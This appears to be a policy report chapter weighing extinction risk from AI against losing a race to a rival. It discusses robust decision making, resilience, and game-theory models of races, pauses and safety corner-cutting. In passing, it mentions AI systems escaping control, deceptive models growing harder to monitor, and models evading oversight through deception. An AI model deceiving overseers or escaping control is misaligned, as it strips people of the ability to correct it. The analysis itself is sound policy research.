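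Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ignorance can produce fat tails. Extreme disasters are so rare that analysts can learn little from past data about what governs them, and this uncertainty raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes, even after they have used all the data. Starting from 22 scientific studies, he estimated a chance of about 5% that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and about 1% that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, but thought there was no clearly better way to estimate them.

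Doubt has the same effect in the two-world example. Someone who is sure that safety is easy puts the chance of extinction without the rule at 0.1%. If safety is hard, that chance is 22%. Someone who thinks safety is easy but allows a 10% chance of being wrong should put the overall chance of extinction at 2.3%, which is more than 20 times higher and comes almost entirely from the possibility that they are wrong.

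Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected benefit of saving one more unit of consumption for the future is infinite, which would justify almost any sacrifice today. To avoid this, he puts a limit on the loss from the end of civilization, much like the value of a statistical life. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that limit, which he thinks can matter more than the discount rate.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution is important but argues that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions, which include strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. The standard analysis still works in the many uncertain situations that don't combine the two.

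Nordhaus's criticism is persuasive for the calculation used here. Extinction counts as 1, so no outcome for people alive today can add an unlimited amount to the expected loss. The expected loss can still become unlimited if an analyst counts future generations without limit. Weitzman's point about ignorance still holds. A government that plans only for the most likely world can badly underestimate its risk, even if the expected loss is finite.

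### Robust decision making, step by step

Decision methods such as maximin rank a fixed list of policies. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which also helps to improve the list (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). A robust policy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

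1. Officials, experts and other interested people agree on their goals, the available policies and the facts they are unsure of. For an AI rule, these might include the size of the lead, the difficulty of alignment and the rival's reaction.

2. Analysts build a computer model and run every policy through hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.

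3. Statistical software searches the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. It might find, for instance, that a six-month pause fails mainly when the lead is under five months and the rival does not slow down.

4. The group compares the policies' strengths and weaknesses. People who disagree about the odds can see which beliefs would justify each choice.

5. The group designs new policies to fix the weaknesses and tests them in the same way. These often include a plan to change course if certain warning signs appear.

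In an early application to climate policy, Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They tested each policy in 1,611 possible futures. Taxes alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. The combination did better in most other futures and only slightly worse where taxes alone did best. They then searched by computer for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

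To apply a very small version of the method to the AI example, suppose officials design a lighter rule that achieves half the original cut in the home risk but raises the rival's chance of leading only to 22%. The table shows each policy's regret in four futures.

| Future | No rule | Original rule | Lighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is hard, G = 0.1 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Safety is hard, G = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0 |
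| Safety is easy, G = 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Safety is easy, G = 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The lighter rule is best in only one of the four futures, but its regret never exceeds about 0.011. The largest regret is 0.039 without a rule and 0.050 with the original one. If officials count any regret above 0.02 as a failure, only the lighter rule passes in all four futures. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears the rival could both accept the lighter rule without settling their dispute. In a related argument for this approach, Lempert (2025) writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised.

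The result depends on the assumption that half of the safety benefit can be had by giving up only a fifth as much of the lead, and on which futures people include. Adding ten more futures in which the rival uses its lead for conquest would make any rule that gives up some of the lead seem to fail more often. Counting futures treats them as equally important, so it can reintroduce a judgment about likelihood without anyone noticing. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether philosophers can justify choosing a policy because it is good enough in many futures, and which version of that standard is best.

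### Applications to AI policy

People have proposed robust decision making for AI more often than they have used it. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for applying it and related methods, partly because AI's effects depend on how technology and society interact. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them, since preparing for the two or three most likely futures is often futile.

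RAND has tested ideas about AI with people instead of a computer model. In two-hour exercises, policymakers, researchers and business leaders respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. Rich Girven reports 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Such exercises can reveal a missing plan or a bad assumption, but 52 sessions can't cover the range of futures that a computer model can.

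The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a simpler test, in which a policy's supporters write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals fail this test. A supporter of a unilateral pause would have to describe what the rival does in month four, and a supporter of racing would have to describe how the winner keeps control of its AI. Writing the story reveals gaps in a plan, but a skilled writer can make an unlikely story sound plausible.

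*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to national strategy. It proposes that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it is less sensitive to a wrong forecast. But if making AI safe is hard and time is short, a strategy that doesn't slow the race may do too little to reduce the risk of extinction.

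### Resilience instead of probability estimates

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policies built on estimates of extinction risk. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but to change society over decades because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They also expect people to remain in control of it.

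Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, like the accidents that car insurers study, or a precise model, like the rules of poker. AI risk has neither. They add that nobody can reliably say how much a restriction would cost, or even whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Multiplying estimates of these probabilities and costs gives a false impression of precision.

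Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that more evidence can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation is unlikely to settle a 10% chance of nuclear war, because it reflects events that have not yet happened. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the first category, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is.

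They object to restrictions partly because they think it is illegitimate for a democratic government to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, requiring AI developers to have a license needs a stronger justification than funding cyber defense, even if both have the same estimated net benefit.

Compromise between the two views of AI is difficult because some measures that would help if one view is right would do harm if the other is. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies could make superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

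They would build policy around resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the harm. They recommend protecting democratic institutions and the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers, and setting up early warning systems. They would put the strongest defenses where an attack would land. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether it will be used for advertising or fraud, but a spam filter can block it either way. They call these policies "no regret" because they help regardless of what AI turns out to be. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of the House together with experts to discuss "no-regrets" preparations for misuse and loss of control, among other risks.

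Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, extends the case to competition between countries. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's success would depend on how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the damage. A country that reaches advanced AI second but handles accidents better could end up ahead. In the break-even test, resilience would lower G. Jackson tests this idea in four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm, but does not include extinction.

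### A reply to the case for resilience

Resilience is weakest against extinction, because it relies on people surviving a shock and recovering from it. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but nobody would be left to repair the damage if AI killed everyone. Early warnings and strong defenses might prevent extinction, but only if people could still stop the system when the warning came.

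Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome. Someone can agree with them about the median and still worry about a 10% chance that they are wrong, because that 10% accounts for nearly all of the extinction risk in the two-world example. They also treat deceptive AI as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. It is less certain now than when they wrote that developers can do this, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor.

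A government cannot avoid betting on probabilities by refusing to estimate them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, though they concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That policy is reasonable if safety is probably easy and dangerous if it is probably hard, so it depends on a judgment about the odds even if nobody states them. Stating a crude range seems better than leaving the estimate hidden, because people can then criticize it.

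Sunstein shares their doubts about the numbers but draws a different conclusion. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting for more information would be imprudent. He names AI as an example. He accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions. His argument answers the claim that regulators need a well-founded probability before they restrict anything. It doesn't justify every restriction, since a long unilateral halt could itself expose a country to a catastrophe of unknown probability.

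Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. How much protection this offers depends on whether the evidence arrives in time for a change of course to help. For a country in a race, it also depends on whether its rival would respond to the same evidence.

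## When restraint serves each country's own interest

The break-even test treats the rival's response as a fixed number, but governments react to each other. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might slow down if the United States did, and might speed up if it expected the United States to race ahead.

Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, where each side's best move depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. People who say that a country has to race are in effect claiming that a race is the only equilibrium. That is true in only some models, depending mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with what a country could win.

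### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), uses the race to build nuclear weapons as an example. A country that builds them loses 1 point but can take 2 from a rival that has none.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave. Deciding whether to use nuclear weapons can be a stag hunt if both countries could retaliate after an attack, but a first strike would weaken the other side's retaliation. The table gives the home country's payoff in both examples.

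| Home country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build weapons | 0 | −2 |
| Builds weapons | 1 | −1 |
| Does not launch weapons | 0 | −5 |
| Launches weapons | −2 | −4 |

Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so two self-interested countries both build and end up with −1 each. Launching, by contrast, is better only if the rival launches, so peace and mutual destruction are both equilibria.

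### How likely doom must be for a pause to pay

The same post applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Each of two countries either builds it or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If someone builds it safely, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. With probability p the winner loses control of its AI, which the post calls doom, and both countries lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The home country's expected payoffs are then:

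- Both pause: 0
- Only the home country builds: (1 − p)W − pD
- Both build: −pD
- Only the rival builds: −(1 − p)W − pD

If the rival pauses, pausing is best when 0 > (1 − p)W − pD, which means p > W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. It falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad and rises to 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. The next table uses W = 1 and D = 9.

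| Chance of doom | Home country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

If the risk of extinction from building AI is 5%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country is better off building whether or not its rival does. If the risk is 20%, the race is a stag hunt, because a country whose rival has paused would be worse off if it built.

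The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be right only if winning were at least as good as doom is bad. On the report's earlier scale, which measures losses from a world where the home country leads safely, the threshold is half of G. It is 5% for someone who considers a rival's lead one tenth as bad as extinction, and about 13% at the break-even G of 0.27.

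The harm of losing the race does not appear in the threshold, even though fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. That harm matters when a country is unsure whether its rival will pause. In this model, pausing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also pauses exceeds (1 − p)W/(pD). With D = 9W, that is 44% when the chance of doom is 20%, but 90% when it is 11%. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the 44% would rise to 55%. A country can therefore prefer a mutual pause and still race because it doesn't trust its rival enough to pause.

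The model assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, because it can stop any later one, and that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If a loser's AI could also escape control, pausing might be a country's best choice even if its rival builds superintelligence. The model also assumes that the gain from winning equals the loss from losing. If the gain is larger, and doom is unlikely enough, both countries may prefer a race to a mutual pause.

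The size of W is harder to settle. A reader of the post pointed out that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure aging have a strong personal motive to get it soon. If winning is half as good as doom is bad, the threshold is 33%. The personal motive could matter more for the head of a company than for a government, since governments seldom base their plans on how long their leaders will live.

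### Cutting corners to finish first

A government can also develop AI more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that started this literature. Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

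Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the model's formulas under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
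| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Raising the maximum capability a team can have makes the race safer, because capability then decides more races and a team gains less by giving up safety. Lower enmity between teams also makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams then take the most risk and are less likely to win in a large field.

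Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether reducing safety would change the result. When every team knows everyone's position, the leader reduces its safety just enough to discourage the team behind it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% at full enmity and 40% at half.

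These high figures depend on the questionable assumption that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than defeat, which gives the team little reason to be careful. At every level of enmity, the model leaves out the possibility that extinction is many times worse than defeat. The model is better evidence of how competition changes behavior than of how likely a disaster is.

### The RAND model and repeated decisions

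*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper by RAND researchers, models when restraint can last if two countries will both build AGI in any case. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on safety, and exactly one gets there first. If either accelerates, the added catastrophic risk lowers both countries' payoffs.

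Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from the added risk is less than 12, and in a stag hunt if it is more. For instance, if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 600, making it 2 percentage points more likely adds an expected loss of exactly 12.

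In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however terrible a catastrophe would be, because one accelerating country is assumed to create the whole risk. The second country adds no danger by accelerating too, so it has no safety reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, which would make it a different game.

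In their appendix, they consider other conditions that would change each country's best choice. If the cautious country were more likely to finish first, caution would be best whatever the rival did. They consider this a reversal of how races usually work, though they mention that accidents could provoke a public backlash and stall a reckless developer. Being second could also be better than being first, since a follower can copy what works. They also discuss the game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other, but they think it is unrealistic for AGI because it would require conditions such as acceleration making the world safer.

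In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose that the added risk carries a penalty of 5, which makes the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma, and that each country commits to one pace for good. Restraint lasts only if the baseline pace earns more from ordinary AI than the faster pace does. The baseline has to earn about 0.8 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 7 more if the chance is 50%.

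Restraint is easier to sustain when each country threatens to accelerate if the other does. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate forever. A country that cheats gets a head start of one round, after which the race is even again and the country faces the full added risk. If both paces bring the same benefits in the meantime, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below about 42%. If the other country needed two rounds to notice, that limit would drop to 24% per round.

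This gives one reason to seek restraint early. A brief head start is worth little when AGI seems a decade away, but once each side thinks the next AI system might decide the race, a short period of undetected cheating could be enough to win. The formal model keeps the chance of AGI arriving constant over time. In reality, that chance would probably rise as the technology improved, so an agreement that had held for years could fail near the end.

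### Pausing when a catastrophe is worse than defeat

The most detailed case that a pause can be in a country's own interest comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each of two states either races, which means a 15% chance that its AI escapes control if it wins, or pauses, which removes that chance. The 15% is higher than the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers but close to the mean. The best choice depends on four quantities:

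- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, a, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − a, so at a = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. It can be greater than 1, which means that a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects the result.

If both states make the same choice, the chance that the stronger one wins is given by a logistic contest function:

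P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

When two states are equally capable, each state's chance of winning, P, is 50%. A state with a capability lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance when σ is 0.1, but only 73% when σ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a capability boost of 0.15, equal to the safety it gives up. If the two were otherwise equally capable and σ is 0.1, the boost raises its chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 82%.

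Suppose the states are equally capable, a is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. Above that value, each state prefers to pause if the other does.

A pause is much harder to justify when the rival keeps racing. If both states race, each state's expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. If one pauses alone, its expected payoff is 0.1824 − 0.1226C. Its chance of winning drops to 18%, while the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only if C exceeds about 8.9.

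For any other inputs, let s be the safety level of a racing state, B = (1 − s)/σ, and L the chance that the state in question loses when both make the same choice. It should pause beside a pausing rival if

C > [a/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and beside a racing rival if

C > [sa/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The next table compares two levels of uncertainty for equal states with a = 1. It also converts C to G, the strategic loss in the break-even test, using G = 1/(1 + C).

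| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause beside a pausing rival if C is above | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The same threshold as G | below 0.39 | below 0.57 |
| Pause beside a racing rival if C is above | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| The same threshold as G | below 0.10 | below 0.32 |
| Chance that a pausing state beats a racing one | 18% | 32% |

Restraint becomes more attractive when luck plays a larger role, because cutting corners no longer makes winning nearly certain. A smaller prize has the same effect. If a is 0.7 and σ is 0.1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The better choice can also depend on what the rival does. At σ = 0.1, a government with a G of 0.2 should pause if it expects its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race.

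### Four possible situations

Combining the thresholds for both states gives four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

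The gap between the states determines which situations can occur. The table gives the ranges of C for each situation when a is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Situation | Equal states | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 2.8 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none |
| Subversion | none | none | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

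A state that is ahead can more easily commit to a pause. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses once C passes 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing, and it still wins 62% of the time. The follower is harder to persuade because it has little chance of winning unless it skips precautions. If C is 3 and the United States is well ahead, the best choice for American interests would be to take every precaution, but the best choice for Chinese interests would be to take none. The follower would have more reason for caution if it worried more about a catastrophe or were promised a larger share of the winner's benefits.

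Diplomats can do most when the decision to pause depends on trust. If equal states put C at 4, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each and a mutual race −0.18. Each should pause if it thinks the other is at least 31% likely to pause. That threshold is fairly low, but two governments that are each confident the other will race would still race. Katzke and Futerman also see the problem as one of trust.

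Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium, but in their model "pause" means developing superintelligence as safely as possible, not halting. One state always wins in the model. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, with no risk at all. A pausing state can even beat a racing one. The result therefore supports strict precautions more directly than it supports a ban.

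A real moratorium would leave both states without superintelligence, so its value depends on how they feel about the world as it is. The simpler model with W and D captures that choice better. The assumption that full precautions bring the risk to zero is also optimistic, since no developer yet knows how to do this. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, the case for it would be weaker.

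Roussel and colleagues also say that a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people see the harm from losing control of AI as growing. They cite an October 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is good evidence of public worry but weaker evidence about C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely people think it is. The people polled also don't decide whether a country races.

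### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, so openness may not calm the rivalry. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that information can either raise or lower the danger. They add luck to the race through a quantity they call decisiveness. The side that performs slightly better almost always wins when decisiveness is high, but a weaker side often wins by chance when it is low.

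Countries that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, since doing so would rarely change the outcome, but those that learn they are close may both cut corners to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first when decisiveness and enmity are high. Otherwise, openness is usually safer than secrecy. In one simulation with high enmity, secrecy became safer once decisiveness reached 6. Roussel and colleagues' two levels of uncertainty correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5, so plausible inputs fall on both sides of that threshold.

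The Cold War offers examples of both effects. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and US Air Force analysts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, accurate information sped up the race. The satellite's launch in October 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own within four months.

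South Africa's bomb program shows how secrecy can prevent a race. The government built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far the program had got. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. For example, American officials in the late 1950s had been misled by a bluff as well as denied information.

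AI capabilities are partly public and partly secret. Anyone can compare the public models, and those comparisons show a close race, which is dangerous to know if a small advantage decides the outcome. Nobody outside the companies knows how good the unreleased models are. If an intelligence agency found out, it might calm its government by reporting a wide gap or alarm it by reporting a narrow one, and the government can't know beforehand which it will be.

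Decisiveness may also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they spent far more on building one and kept the work far more secret. If AI follows this pattern, countries will have less reason to cut corners while the path to superintelligence is unclear than when they think they know the last few steps.

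### How safety research can make a race more dangerous

Safety research, which seems to reduce the danger without slowing anyone down, can backfire if a country responds to a safer technology by using it sooner or more aggressively. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes follow the car in front more closely.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a country can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In the paper's low-enmity example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both countries wait while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is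 below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at once.

Partial progress in reducing that chance can be worse than none. If researchers cut it from 21% to 16% and the model's other inputs stay the same, both countries stop waiting, and the overall chance of a disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. If further research cut the danger to 5%, the overall chance would fall back to about 5%, nearly as low as when both countries waited.

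Safety research still reduces the risk if countries are already deploying the most dangerous version, because they can't respond by deploying something worse. Stafford and colleagues find that this is more common when enmity is high, since bitter rivals deploy early anyway. The danger that safety research will backfire is greatest when fear of an accident is the main restraint on both sides. A government that funds alignment research could guard against this by setting in advance how safe a system must be before anyone may use it, so that a small improvement doesn't become an excuse to deploy.

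In the same model, the danger of a close race depends on the level of enmity. If enmity is moderate, the follower stays out until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower is reasonably capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Keeping such a rival slightly behind could then be riskier than letting it catch up. This complicates the usual argument for a lead, which is based only on what the leader does with it.

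A country may also do less for safety if its rival's carelessness can hurt it anyway. When tests by the loser of the race can cause a disaster too, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, if neither side knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is the usual problem with a public good such as clean air, which people can enjoy whether or not they help provide it.

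Helping the more careful side has similar complications. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens if a government or chip supplier makes computing power cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes the race safe because the favored developer gets so far ahead that it can take every precaution. A small one can do harm by bringing the competitors closer together or giving the favored developer more reason to spend on performance. Subsidies usually help if the favored developer is much more safety-conscious, but often don't if it is only somewhat more careful.

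Raising the price of chips for everyone would not necessarily reduce the risk either. In the same model, higher prices make identical developers safer only if extra computing power improves performance more than it improves safety. If safety research needs just as many chips, higher prices slow that research as well as the development of dangerous AI. A government that restricts computing power would therefore do well to leave enough for safety researchers.

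### Short races, sabotage and first strikes

Whether regulation helps depends on how much of the race is left. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever behavior is most successful. If the race will end soon, speed matters most, and carelessness tends to spread. If the end is far away, careless developers face the consequences for longer, and safe behavior spreads without much outside help.

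In one model of a short race, developers tend to copy a careless rival who works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one if carelessness carries a risk of disaster below 78%. Careful development is better for the group if that risk is above 33%. Regulation therefore helps between 33% and 78%, where carelessness benefits the developer but harms the group. Above 78% developers are careful anyway, and below 33% regulation does more harm than good.

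That last result should not reassure anyone about extinction. A disaster in this model wipes out what a developer has earned but does no other harm, so a 30% risk can be worth taking for a large prize. Han and colleagues get similar results when a setback hurts other developers too, but the harm is still lost earnings, which is far less than extinction. The general point about timing is more useful, because a regulator who expects superintelligence in two years has more reason to worry about a race than one who expects it in thirty.

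A government can also try to slow its rival instead of speeding up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the main equilibrium. The possibilities of "wonder weapons" and of striking first both make the rivalry worse.

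Root also finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, whereas it can sustain restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Repetition gives countries time to punish cheating, but also time to damage each other. Which effect is stronger depends on what they can do between rounds. Root's final model adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, which can create the conditions for cooperation. This result agrees with the other models in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint worthwhile.

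### What the models leave out

The values of W, D and C in these models are judgments about outcomes nobody has seen, and small changes in them can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the true values. The philosophy teacher's post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, which meets the threshold if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. But company leaders who give such figures have kept building, perhaps because they don't expect their competitors to stop.

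Most of the models also assume that both countries agree on the risk. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9, and that American officials put the chance of doom at 20% while Chinese officials put it at 2%. The Americans would pause if the Chinese did. But the Chinese would build anyway, since they expect to gain 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 by building alone, and the Americans would then build too. Because one skeptical government is enough to cause a race, convincing the less worried side can achieve more than further alarming the side that already wants to stop.

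Treating a country as a single player hides the separate incentives of its leaders and companies. A president facing an election in two years may care more about being seen to win than about a risk that might materialize in ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government might then mistake this domestic race for proof that the nation has to hurry. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that people can be racing in earnest even when it is unclear that going fast is in their own selfish interest.

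Third countries barely appear in these models. If the United States and China both paused, a developer elsewhere might eventually catch up, and both governments would have to consider that before agreeing. For now, few countries have enough chips and expertise to compete, but cheaper training could change that.

The models show when a government would want to keep a promise, but not how it could convince its rival that it was doing so. In a stag hunt, neither side gains by cheating on a pause that the other is observing, so inspectors mainly need to reassure each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need to catch cheating quickly enough for punishment to deter it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that could be self-enforcing, in which the leader shares some technology and the follower stays out of the dangerous part of the race.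 The leader would still need a way to know that the follower had stopped.

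## How governments have weighed the two risks since 2023

Governments have mostly argued about one of the two risks at a time and have seldom put a number on either, unlike the governments in game-theory models, which compare expected losses before they act.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control, but they did not agree on any specific rules. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, though his order gave officials no power to block those models. The order listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one reason to monitor a model.

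President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and three days later made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Neither president published an estimate of the chance of extinction, or of how much a reporting rule would reduce the US lead.

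### California's SB 1047

The first big American fight over a binding rule concerned California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The bill didn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm, so courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

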